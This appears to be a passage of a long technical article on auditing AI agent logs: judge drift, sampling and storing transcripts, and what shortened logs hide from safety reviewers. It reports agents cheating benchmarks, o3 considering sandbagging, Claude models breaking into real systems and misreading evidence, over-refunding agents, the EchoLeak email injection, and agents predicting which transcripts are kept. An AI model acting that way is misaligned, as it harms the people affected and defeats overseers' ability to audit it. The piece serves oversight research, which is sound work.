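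Updating a model can change how it scores as a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% differed from the previous version's. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, so someone who read only the reasons would not have noticed the problem.

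Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge on a fixed set of relevant examples before using it. The test takes about 200 calls and costs $10 at the illustration's prices. The set needs both clean and faulty examples, but if they are unusually clear cases, the test can exaggerate how much the new judge differs from the old one. The newest Gemma model was stricter than its predecessor by 0.30 standard deviations on the test set and by 0.11 on ordinary proposals.

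A provider may also update a judge without telling anyone. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of human-labelled examples and regularly having the current judge rescore some of them. Changes in the agent can't affect these old examples, so a change in the gap between scores and labels must come from the judge. In tests on chatbot answers, the method detected a switch to another model version in all 60 runs. However, *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can also lose agreement with people when the agents' work changes. The fixed examples cannot reveal this, so detecting it requires human labels on recent transcripts.

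Even a small engineering change can effectively produce a different agent. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the definitions of agents' tools without changing what the tools could do. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the definitions and the model. Combining all of a domain's functions into one tool lowered the success rate by a median of 19 percentage points.

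If the agent changes halfway through a log, the overall rate is still a valid average, but it may not match the rate for either version. The analyst should make each period a stratum and report its rate separately. In the illustration, splitting the 1,000 labels between two equal periods gives a standard error of 0.39 points for each period's rate and 0.55 points for the difference between them. If the judge changes, the analyst can instead have one version score the whole log, which costs at most another $5,000.

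A change to the human reviewers' rubric, by contrast, changes the definition of a violation. Reviewers can relabel a random sample of the earlier transcripts under the new rubric, and the analyst can use the differences between the old and new labels to correct the rest, as with an expert's verdicts.

### Tuning on the transcripts that measure the result

An analyst who finds five missed violations in a random audit will want to add them to the judge's instructions. The new judge may then flag all five, leaving no misses in the sample, while still missing most of the other 475 or so violations in the log. If the analyst uses the same labels to correct the new judge, the estimate can be almost 0.48 points too low, and the standard error will be too small.

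The simplest remedy is to hold out some labels at random before anyone starts tuning. With 1,000 labels, the analyst might use 300 to write the judge's instructions and 700 to measure the result. The analyst must not use the 700 to choose between drafts or decide when to stop revising. Riaño notes that such choices make the selected model depend on the held-out cases, and that refitting it later on the full sample doesn't remove the dependence.

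Cross-fitting, the remedy for overfitted score conversions, lets the analyst use every label both to fit a conversion and to measure the gaps. With five random folds of 200 labels, the final estimate is

(1/5) Σ [*M*₍ₖ₎ + *D*₍ₖ₎],

where *M*₍ₖ₎ is the log's average score after a conversion fitted on the 800 labels outside fold *k*, and *D*₍ₖ₎ is the average gap between labels and converted scores within fold *k*. van der Laan and van der Laan show that this kind of estimate is unbiased if all fitting and tuning leave out the fold in question.

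Cross-fitting suits automatic conversions, which need no new judge calls. Held-out labels are better for instructions that a person writes, because cross-fitting is impractical there. Five versions of the judge would have to read the whole log, which would cost $25,000, and the author could not forget the transcripts from one fold while writing instructions for the next.

### Looking at results before the audit is finished

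A 95% interval has its stated coverage only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. An analyst who checks the interval as labels arrive, and stops once it excludes a rate that an operator has claimed, breaks this condition. If the analyst calculates an interval after every 100 labels up to 1,000, at least one of the ten will miss the true rate in about 19% of audits. Stopping when the estimate looks favourable also biases it.

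Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse. Li tested a common procedure that runs an ordinary 5% significance test after every new observation, comparing the judge with human labels on the most recent observations. The procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

The alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds such intervals with imaginary bets. For each possible rate, the analyst starts with $1 and bets against that rate as each label arrives. If the rate is correct, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every rate for which the balance is still below $20. The analyst can stop at any time, and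 the interval will still be valid.

An always-valid 95% interval is about 55% wider than an ordinary one, assuming a normal approximation and a standard method tuned for the planned sample size. Matching the ordinary width takes about 2.4 times as many labels. For the illustration's Neyman design, the interval would extend 0.84 points to either side instead of 0.54. Unequal sampling can widen the interval further. Hsu and Shekhar find that very small selection probabilities force the analyst to place smaller bets, and in some of their experiments, uniform sampling did better than adaptive methods.

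Stopping when an interval is narrow enough, rather than because of the result, can still underestimate the rate of rare behaviour, because the narrowest intervals come from samples with too few violations. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a Bayesian stopping rule that addresses this by treating the interval as five times wider whenever the estimated rate is below 1%. The rule saved between 57% and 97% of planned test runs across nine settings and changed the scores very little. However, the safeguard for low rates was never active in this main experiment, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. The rule also requires results to come in random order and from the same conditions throughout, so an agent update midway would undermine it.

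An analyst who plans a single early look at the results can use a 97.5% interval at that look and again at the end. This keeps the overall chance of error within 5%, but makes each interval 14% wider than an ordinary 95% interval. Offsetting the extra width takes about 31% more labels. An audit drawn in waves doesn't need this adjustment if the analyst fixes the number and sizes of the waves beforehand and calculates the reported interval only at the end.

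## Choosing what to keep at the moment of recording

In the audits so far, the analyst had the whole log and a question before drawing a sample. An operator who can't store every transcript in full has to draw the sample while the agents are running, before anyone knows what a later analyst will ask.

Internet engineers have faced the same problem, because routers produce a short record of every transmission, far too many to keep. Duffield, Lund and Thorup, in *Priority sampling estimating arbitrary subset sums*, point out that an engineer who knew all the future questions could keep a counter for each. Nobody had a counter for the Slammer worm, but once analysts had identified its signature (404-byte packets sent to port 1434), they traced its history by searching a database of transmissions sampled earlier. Duffield and colleagues also imagine a retailer that matches old sales records with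 weather data to learn how many days of rain it takes to raise sales of rain gear. Because a later question can depend on details that nobody thought relevant, they argue for keeping full records of a sample. At Google, Coehlo, Merchant and Stokely, in *Uncertainty in Aggregate Estimates from Sampled Distributed Traces*, used sampled records to estimate quantities that engineers had not measured directly, partly for "lack of perfect foresight".

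Some operators can avoid dropping transcripts by removing duplicates. In *The Hidden Footprint* (2026), seven agent frameworks stored between 188 and 1,254 kilobytes for the same scripted run, in which the agent read 183 kilobytes of material. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for recording what software does, advises in its guide *Sampling* against sampling when a system produces only tens of small records per second or fewer. The illustration's 100,000 runs, spread over a month, amount to one every 26 seconds, so sampling them makes sense only if each run is large, for instance if it includes a five-gigabyte snapshot of the agent's working environment.

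### Keeping a run by its hash

The simplest rule is to keep each run with the same probability. The recorder, the program that saves transcripts, can decide by putting the run's identifier through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. It scales this number to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps the run if the result is below the sampling rate. At a rate of 2%, it keeps a run with a scaled hash of 0.013 and drops one with a scaled hash of 0.47.

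Any computer can repeat this calculation later and get the same answer. The samples are also nested. A 2% store holds the runs with hashes below 0.02, so an operator can halve it by deleting those with hashes of 0.01 or more. An agent that can read its own identifier might work out whether the recorder will keep its transcript, so it is prudent to add a secret key to the identifier before hashing.

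As in the earlier audits, the sampling rate must never be zero. Ertl (2021), in *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces*, also requires that the rate not depend on the random number that decides whether a run is kept. An operator breaks this condition by checking which runs the hash would drop and then raising the rate for the interesting ones.

OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specifies the same method in mirror image. It takes a random number *R* of 56 binary digits, usually from the end of the identifier, and compares it with a rejection threshold

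*T* = (1 − *p*) × 2⁵⁶,

where *p* is the sampling probability. The recorder keeps the item if *R* is at least *T*, and saves the threshold with it. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* explains how to decode the threshold. The value "c", for example, is the hexadecimal digit for 12, so the recorder rejects 12/16 of the items and keeps 25%. One divided by this probability gives the "adjusted count", here 4, which is the inverse-probability weight from the earlier audits. At 2%, the stored threshold is "fae14" and the adjusted count is 50. The specification is still in development.

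### A fixed amount of storage

A hash rule fixes the sampling rate but not the size of the store, which doubles if the number of runs doubles. Reservoir sampling fixes the size instead. The recorder fills *k* slots with the transcripts of the first *k* runs. For each later run, numbered *i*, the recorder draws a random whole number from 1 to *i*. If the number is *k* or less, the new transcript replaces the one in that slot. Otherwise, the recorder discards the new transcript.

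At every point, each run so far is equally likely to be in the store. The new run, run *i*, enters with probability *k*/*i*. An earlier run was in the store with probability *k*/(*i* − 1), and the probability that the new run does not replace it is (*i* − 1)/*i*. The product of these two probabilities is also *k*/*i*.

In the illustration, a reservoir with 1,920 slots for the 96,000 unflagged runs would keep 2% of them, each with a weight of 50. With twice as many runs, the weight would be 100. The recorder has to count every unflagged run, because the final weight depends on the total. A reservoir that runs for years replaces more and more of its early transcripts. Starting a new one each month avoids this and makes each month a stratum.

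The count of unflagged runs is useful for hash sampling too. A 2% hash rule keeps 1,920 of the 96,000 unflagged runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 43. An analyst who knows the total can weight each kept run by 96,000 divided by the number actually kept, instead of by exactly 50. For a behaviour that occurs in 90% of unflagged runs, this lowers the standard error of the estimated count from about 2,060 to 650. For rare behaviour it makes almost no difference.

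Sometimes a few runs matter far more than the rest, for example when they account for most of the money agents spend. Duffield and colleagues' priority sampling is more likely to keep large items, while holding the store at a fixed size. The recorder divides each run's spending by a random number between 0 and 1 to get its priority, and keeps the *k* runs with the highest priorities. The highest priority among the discarded runs is the threshold τ. In the estimate, each stored run counts as the larger of τ and its own spending.

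Suppose τ is $400. A run that spent $10 is kept only if its random number is below 10/400, and then counts as $400, so on average it contributes the correct $10. A run that spent $1,000 is always kept and counts as $1,000. To count violations instead of dollars, the analyst gives the $10 run a weight of 40 and the $1,000 run a weight of 1.

No unbiased method that stores *k* items can have a smaller total variance than priority sampling with *k* + 1 items. Mario Szegedy proved this in 2006, and *Simple Analysis of Priority Sampling* (Daliri, Freire and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter proof of the variance bound. *Stream sampling for variance-optimal estimation of subset sums* (Cohen, Duffield and colleagues, 2008) describes a related method that minimises the average variance over all possible subsets of a given size. Samples from several servers are also easy to combine with this method.

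These results apply only to totals of the quantity used to set the priorities. Sampling by spending can give poor estimates for later questions unrelated to money. A run that spent nothing has a priority of zero, so it can enter the store only after every run with some spending is already in it. Adding a fixed amount to every run's spending, as Pinterest does with its risk scores, gives runs that spent nothing a chance of being kept.

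### Deciding at the start of a run or after its end

An operator can decide whether to keep a run when it starts, based on the task, the customer, the model version and the available tools. This is simple and avoids recording runs that won't be kept. But the operator can't then be sure of keeping every run that ends in an error or that the judge will flag. That requires storing all transcripts temporarily and deciding after each run ends.

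Software engineers mostly prefer to decide what to keep after a request has finished. According to *Gleaner* (2026), a study of monitoring for cloud software, engineers widely consider random selection at the start inadequate because it keeps mostly ordinary requests and probably discards rare ones. This is a good argument when the aim is to diagnose faults, but an analyst estimating a rate also needs ordinary runs.

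Tools built for web requests need different settings for agents. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) waits 30 seconds by default before choosing whether to keep a record, and it holds up to 50,000 records in memory. It would keep or drop an hour-long agent run based on the first 30 seconds. Holding 50,000 transcripts of the average length that Kapoor and colleagues measured would take 23 gigabytes of memory. An optional size limit makes the tool drop any larger record immediately, which would give the longest runs an inclusion probability of zero.

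It is safer to write every run to disk and decide whether to keep it after it has finished and the judge has read it. If this takes a day per run, the operator in the illustration has about 3,300 runs waiting at any time. With five-gigabyte snapshots, these runs occupy 17 terabytes, which costs about $330 a month at the storage price used earlier.

An operator can also record only a sample of runs and choose which of those recordings to keep when the runs end. If the recorder follows a random half of all runs and keeps every flagged run in that half, each flagged run it keeps has a weight of 2.

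### Keeping the parts of a multi-agent run together

An agent often hands parts of its task to other agents, which may run on different machines and write separate records. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run consists of tens to a few hundred recorded steps, including the hand-overs between agents. If the recorder samples each part independently, it will almost never keep a complete run. With 80 parts and a 90% chance of keeping each, it would keep only about one run in 4,600 complete.

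The solution is to give all the parts of a run the same random number. The main agent passes its run identifier to every agent it starts, and each machine hashes that identifier to get the number. If all machines use the same rate, they keep either every part or none. OpenTelemetry gives an example with unequal rates, in which one program keeps everything, another keeps one record in ten and a third keeps one in 1,000. Because they share a random number, one request in 1,000 has a complete record, compared with one in 10,000 if each program decided independently. If the agents must have separate identifiers, the operator can attach the same random number to all of them.

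The recorder also has to keep the whole run if the judge flags any one sub-agent's work, so it can't decide whether to keep any part until the last sub-agent has finished.

*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes keeping selected steps of each record instead of whole records. Ertl shows that partial records can still give unbiased estimates, and often more precise ones than complete records alone, if the recorder saves the sampling rate of every step. But partial records are risky when a question concerns something that did not happen. In Ertl's example, a request calls program A and then program B. If the recorder keeps only the first call, the request looks like one that called A but not B. In an agent log, a deletion that the user approved would look unauthorised if the recorder had dropped the approval. For agents, keeping fewer complete runs is therefore better than keeping parts of more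 runs.

### A small record for every run and full copies of some

A workable design keeps a small record of every run, a full copy of every flagged run, and a full copy of a random sample of the rest.

The small record contains the run's identifier, task, model version, tools, length, outcome, judge score and sampling probability. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, lists permissions as something else agent logs can include. Permissions take up little space and are worth adding, because whether an action broke a rule may depend on what the agent was allowed to do at the time. At one kilobyte per run, the small records for the whole log take up 100 megabytes. They give the exact size of every stratum and show that a run took place even if its transcript is gone.

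Evidence from Alibaba suggests that people will look for runs that the recorder dropped. Over 30 days, about 27% of engineers' searches for particular records failed because the company's sampling rules had discarded those records (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The rules already combined selection at the start with selection at the end. *Mint*, the paper reporting this, proposes keeping basic information about every request and full details for a sample, which reduced storage to 2.7% of the original volume. Agent transcripts would probably compress less well, because the method relies on many requests following the same pattern.

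In the illustration, the operator keeps all 4,000 flagged runs and a random 2% of the 96,000 others, or about 5,920 full transcripts. A year later, someone asks about a behaviour that nobody had looked for. Suppose it occurred in 300 runs, spread evenly over the log, so that 12 of them are flagged and 288 are not. The store contains all 12 and, on average, 5.76 of the 288. Weighting the unflagged ones by 50 gives

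12 + 50 × 5.76 = 300,

with a standard error of √(288 × 0.98/0.02) ≈ 119. If the store happens to contain six of the unflagged cases, the estimate is 312 and the exact 95% interval runs from about 120 to 660. This is imprecise, but it rules out both a handful of cases and several thousand.

A store of flagged runs alone would contain the same 12 cases but support no estimate, because it wouldn't show how common the behaviour is among unflagged runs. Flagged runs make up 4% of the log, so an analyst might multiply 12 by 25 to get 300. That total is right only because the behaviour happens to be equally common among flagged and unflagged runs. If the judge had flagged 60 of the 300 runs with the behaviour, the same calculation would give 1,500.

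The table shows how the result depends on the share of unflagged runs the operator keeps. The storage cost assumes a five-gigabyte snapshot per run.

| Share of unflagged runs kept | Full copies | Unflagged cases in store, on average | Standard error | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,000 | 0 | no estimate | $400 |
| 1% | 4,960 | 2.9 | 169 | $500 |
| 2% | 5,920 | 5.8 | 119 | $590 |
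| 5% | 8,800 | 14.4 | 74 | $880 |
| 10% | 13,600 | 28.8 | 51 | $1,360 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 288 | 0 | $10,000 |

OpenTelemetry's guide says that in high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less commonly represents the rest very accurately. For rare behaviour, the number of stored cases matters more than the percentage of transcripts kept. Here a 1% sample would contain about three unflagged cases on average, and about 6% of such samples would contain none.

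Keeping every flagged run makes the estimate for this behaviour less precise. A uniform sample of 5.92% of all runs would take the same space and reduce the standard error from 119 to 69. But it would contain only about 142 of the 2,400 violations the judge caught, and a safety team will usually want all of them. The flagged runs are also useful for new questions about related misconduct. If the judge had flagged all 300 cases of this behaviour, for example, the store would contain every one.

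The operator still has to find the cases among the 5,920 stored transcripts. A new judge can read them all for about $300, and reviewers can then label an audit sample drawn with fresh random numbers. If reviewers label a quarter of the stored unflagged runs, each label has a weight of 4 × 50 = 200. Labelling every stored transcript would cost $59,200 and still leave a standard error of 119, because that error comes from the transcripts the operator did not keep.

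### Rebuilding the weights years later

The recorder should save each run's inclusion probability with the run, because operators change their settings. Suppose an operator kept 3% of unflagged runs in one month and 1% in the next, with 48,000 such runs in each. An analyst who knows only that the average rate was 2% will use a weight of 50. If the 288 unflagged cases all occurred in the second month, the estimate for them will average 144, half the true number, whereas the correct weight of 100 would give 288 on average.

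When several rules can keep a run, its weight depends on the probability that at least one of them keeps it. Suppose one rule keeps 2% of all unflagged runs and another keeps 5% of long ones. If the rules use separate random numbers, the probability of keeping a long unflagged run is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%. If they share a random number, it is 5%. The name of the rule that kept the run is not enough to calculate either figure. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* can save both this name and the combined threshold, but the two options are still experimental. The project is also developing an *Adaptive Tail Sampling Processor*, which adjusts its rates automatically and writes the rate into every record it keeps.

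Later deletions change the weights again. Under OpenTelemetry's rules, a later stage can lower an item's probability of being kept but never raise it, because it can't restore what an earlier stage dropped. If a stage makes the probability unknown, it has to erase the threshold so that analysts don't use a false weight.

When people save interesting transcripts by hand, the probability that any given transcript is saved is unknown. Suppose a support engineer saves 40 unflagged runs after customers complain. If the operator has kept the identifiers, the hash function and the secret key, the analyst can check which of the 40 the 2% rule would have kept anyway. Those runs, probably one or none, keep their weight of 50. The analyst has to leave the others out of the estimate.

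The operator also needs to save the judge's score from the time of the decision, along with the judge's version and the cut-off for flagging a run. A newer judge might clear some of the 4,000 flagged runs, but their weight would still be 1. It helps to store new scores and summaries separately and leave the transcripts unchanged. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends this for agents' memories because material removed in a rewrite can't be restored.

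Finally, the operator should record how many runs the system lost through crashes, size limits or full memory. The operator can check this against the small records, because the weights of all stored transcripts should add up to roughly the number of runs. In the illustration, the total should be 100,000, give or take about 2,200. If the store contains only 1,500 unflagged transcripts, the total is 79,000, which means some transcripts were lost in a way the weights don't reflect.

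## What truncated logs lose for later safety review

An operator can save space by keeping complete copies of only a random share of runs, and can still estimate rates from them years later. The operator can also shorten every transcript, for example by cutting long tool outputs or keeping only a summary. Both methods produce a truncated log, which lacks whole transcripts or parts of them. The missing material determines which questions a safety reviewer can no longer answer.

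| Missing from the log | A question the reviewer can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Whole runs | What happened in this particular run? |
| The middle of long transcripts | Did the agent check the customer's identity before changing the booking? |
| Most of each tool output | What had the agent read before it acted? |
| Reasoning | What reason did the agent give for its action? |
| Instructions and permissions | Did the agent have permission to do this? |
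| Records past their expiry date | Did the problem discovered today also occur last year? |

### What each cut removes

If an operator keeps only a small random sample of runs, any particular run will probably be lost. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 stored test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into real systems at three organisations because a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed. A random 2% sample of these runs would have had only an 11% chance of including at least one of the six.

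Cutting the middle of a transcript removes the steps between the request and the result, which can make proper conduct look like a violation. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested automatic safeguards that used a digest of the evidence to check an agent's planned changes to airline and shop records. In the cases Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the digest left out facts such as the order's status and the customer's authentication. A human reviewer with the same digest could make the same mistake.

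Software that shortens tool outputs can't predict which lines will matter later. The method in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* repeatedly trims the longest outputs, starting with those in the lowest-priority category. But when a coding agent looks up a repository's history, the command is a single line that looks like ordinary work, so a reviewer needs the output to tell whether the history contained the finished solution.

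Without the reasoning, a reviewer can't distinguish agents that acted identically for different reasons. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a capability test and then answered honestly. With the reasoning removed, the transcript would have looked the same as one from a model that never considered doing badly. Reasoning is still imperfect evidence, since models don't write down everything that influences them.

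Missing instructions make it hard to judge whether an action was wrong. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer needs the full instructions and constraints to decide whether an agent exploited a loophole. In the break-ins, the prompts included a statement that the models had no internet access, but no list of the systems they could attack. One model recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was part of the exercise. A reviewer who has the prompt can see that nobody had authorised this target or explicitly ruled it out.

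The most drastic truncation keeps only the request and the final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions just as often because the text it read was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

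Adding a note in a truncated log that the agent called a certain tool helps only a little. *AgentCanary* (2026) explains that such a note leaves out the reasoning before the call and the call's effect on the system.

### What people found by re-reading full logs

Evaluators discovered several well-known cases of cheating by reading transcripts of runs that had scored well. Kirgis and colleagues list coding agents that found later versions of the code in the repository's history, web agents that opened the benchmark's data set on the website Hugging Face, and hacking agents that found the answers in blog posts. Other agents were supposed to reproduce a study's figures by running its scripts, but copied them from text files instead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also uses AI tools to search transcripts for cheating and then fixes the tests, according to its *Analyzing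 Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

Transcripts also revealed harm to customers in airline tests, where some agents refunded or charged them more than double the correct amount. To recognise this, a reviewer needs both the amount in the tool call and the policy or booking record that determines the correct amount. A log that kept only the tool calls would show the refund amount but give no sign that it was wrong.

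Re-reading logs can also clear an agent or raise its score. Kirgis and colleagues mention that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, had led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

Anthropic was able to revise its explanation of the break-ins because it still had the full transcripts. In July, it attributed them mainly to operational failure, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning. For a later assessment, it showed each tool output from one Claude Mythos 5 transcript separately to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the July report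 should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. If Anthropic had written a summary in July and deleted the transcripts, later reviewers would have had the first explanation but not the evidence against it.

The July search had also missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they included a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million it selected. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If the tool outputs had been cut to a few hundred characters each, many of the web addresses would probably have been missing.

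### Why weights can't repair a cut inside every transcript

If an operator deletes whole runs at random, the remaining complete transcripts can represent the deleted ones. Removing the tool outputs from every transcript leaves no complete transcript to represent the others, so those outputs have an inclusion probability of zero.

Let *yᵢ* be the label that a reviewer would give the full transcript *i*, and *xᵢ* the label for the shortened version. An audit of shortened transcripts, with the correct weights, gives on average the mean of the *xᵢ*. Its bias is therefore

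(1/*N*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*),

which depends neither on the inclusion probabilities nor on the number of labels. Suppose that shortening hides the decisive evidence in 30% of the violations in the illustration, or 864 of 2,880. The audit will then give 2.02% on average instead of 2.88%. Labelling all 100,000 shortened transcripts would cost $1 million and give exactly 2.02%, with no sampling error.

An analyst needs complete copies of a random sample of transcripts that includes long runs. Transcripts short enough to avoid truncation are not a reliable substitute, because the violation rate in short runs may be quite different.

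### Grading the same transcripts in full and shortened form

The analyst can use such a sample to measure how much shortening changes the measured rate. Reviewers label each sampled transcript in full and shortened form, and the analyst averages the differences *yᵢ* − *xᵢ* between the full and shortened labels. Adding this average to the rate in the shortened log gives an unbiased estimate of the true rate. This is the difference estimator with the shortened transcript's label in place of the judge's score.

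Different people should read the full and truncated versions of a transcript, because a reviewer who has seen the full version will remember what is missing from the truncated one. But two reviewers sometimes disagree even about the same text. The analyst can estimate how often this happens by having two people read some of the transcripts in full.

Suppose reviewers grade the full and shortened versions of 1,000 random transcripts from the illustration. If shortening hides 864 violations across the whole log and creates no false ones, the measured violation rates will differ by 0.86 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.29 points. Grading 1,000 full transcripts and 1,000 different shortened ones would take the same number of labels but give a standard error of 0.69 points, because the two samples would also differ by chance in how many violations they contained.

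A smaller test can reuse the labels from an earlier audit. In the Neyman design, reviewers had already labelled the full versions of 225 flagged transcripts and found about 135 violations. Having other reviewers read the shortened versions costs $2,250. If shortening hides 30% of these violations, the test will measure that share with a standard error of about four percentage points. It provides little information about the violations the judge missed, because the sample contains only about four of them, and shortening may tend to remove the evidence for those violations.

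*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed comparison of this kind. A model with 12 billion parameters summarised 900 agent transcripts without any indication of which rules it would later check. The same model then checked each rule, once using the summary and once using the full transcript. The scores below give the probability that the model rates a transcript with a violation as more suspicious than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

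| Test | Summary | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Office and personal tasks, rules that combine several facts | 0.777 | 0.706 |
| Airline and shop service, single forbidden actions | 0.938 | 0.830 |
| Sabotage by agents that operate a computer | 0.770 | 0.896 |

The summaries did significantly better than the full transcripts on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four. The summaries can't contain more evidence than the full transcripts, but a small model finds a fact more easily in 2,000 tokens than in 30,000. When the model first had to list the relevant actions in the full transcript, the summaries no longer had a significant advantage. The labels also came from scripts that read the tool results, so these eight sets mostly tested facts that a good summary of actions would include.

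The summaries did worse when the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, as in the sabotage test, or when a rule concerned what a message said. Some summaries also did not record whether the user or the agent had taken an action, which caused false alarms. One summary with fixed headings reduced ten purchases to a single line without the amounts. Leaving out the user's messages was especially harmful. On a rule against emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, a bare list of tool calls and extracted details scored 0.480, compared with 0.840 for the prose summaries. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original transcripts, because every later check will miss any fact the summary omits.

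A comparison of cut and full logs may also show no loss because the grader uses the evidence poorly. Im's judge normally saw at most 600 characters of each tool result, and only the beginning and end of transcripts longer than 12,000 characters. Im selected 120 runs that people had labelled, 57 of which exceeded the limit, and had the judge reread them uncut. Its agreement with the human labels rose by at most two percentage points. In 11 of these runs, the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed all 11 when it read the cut versions and ten when it read the full ones. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. A short record of every change would therefore have been enough to detect these violations, but not to decide whether a permitted change had the right content.

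*Claw-Eval* (2026) found something similar with a judge that was given the conversation and tool calls but not the server's logs. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a combination of rules and judges caught. When the logs were added to its input, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. Fixed rules that checked the details of the tool calls found those 12 violations. To learn whether evidence is missing, the analyst should therefore use the best available reviewers, and a small paired sample makes human reviewers affordable.

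Removing the reasoning can change a judge's verdict in either direction. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcripts of the break-ins. For Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when it saw only the user's messages, tool calls and outputs. For another model, the monitor raised an alarm only when it could read the reasoning, in which the model had noticed and described the harm it was causing. An operator who stores the reasoning separately can have the judge grade each transcript both with and without it.

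All these comparisons used language models as graders, so they don't show how much a trained human reviewer would miss. The results also depend on the question asked and how the logs were shortened. An operator who wants to shorten a log should run the test before deleting the originals, and keep complete logs for a random share of later runs so that reviewers can repeat the test when a new question arises.

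### Investigating a single incident

To explain an incident, investigators need the record of the run in which it happened. If a customer in the illustration reports that an agent deleted their files, the audit's estimate of 2.9% doesn't show whether this happened, who asked for it or what the agent had read beforehand. A stored run with a weight of 50 can't replace that record, because the other 49 runs it represents are not copies of it.

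*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups: the way developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. For example, a support agent may give a customer generic advice because the order database temporarily refused its requests. Without the error message from the database, an investigator could easily blame the model.

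Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data, a vulnerability called EchoLeak that Microsoft has fixed. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public reports don't explain why the assistant complied. It may have misidentified the instructions as the user's request, or it may have identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. To determine which happened and whether the fix was adequate, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and a history of changes to the product's defences.

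Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to extend this list for attacks on agents. They want operators to record what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which person or agent delegated each task, whose permissions each tool call used, and what the agents told one another. The record should distinguish the freedom an agent had by design from the freedom it had during the run, for instance by showing whether a person approved a change before it took effect. For an agent that operates a screen, the position of a click means little unless the record also shows what was there, such as an "approve" button.

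They also recommend storing the agent's full context in a tamper-proof form, because manipulated text may exist only during the run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) follow the same principle in their auditing system, HarnessAudit, which collects evidence through channels that the agents can't alter. But more detail is not always enough. Wang and colleagues note that timestamps and operation names can't replace the inputs and results themselves.

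An investigation may also involve replaying part of the run. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the middle of the incident transcripts and changed some of the text to see what they did next. In one experiment, it inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Claude Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Investigators can't run such an experiment from a summary, because the results can depend on the exact order of the text.

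The agent's own software may also shorten the context during a run, as happened twice to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility jumped from nearly zero to about 40% after the second shortening. The operator should therefore store both the original text and the shortened version that the model read.

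### How long the records last

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log their activity automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. High-risk systems include those used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and some that are part of regulated products. An ordinary coding assistant would usually not count as high-risk. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not list tool calls, memory changes or delegation among the things to record. They also warn that six months may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually.

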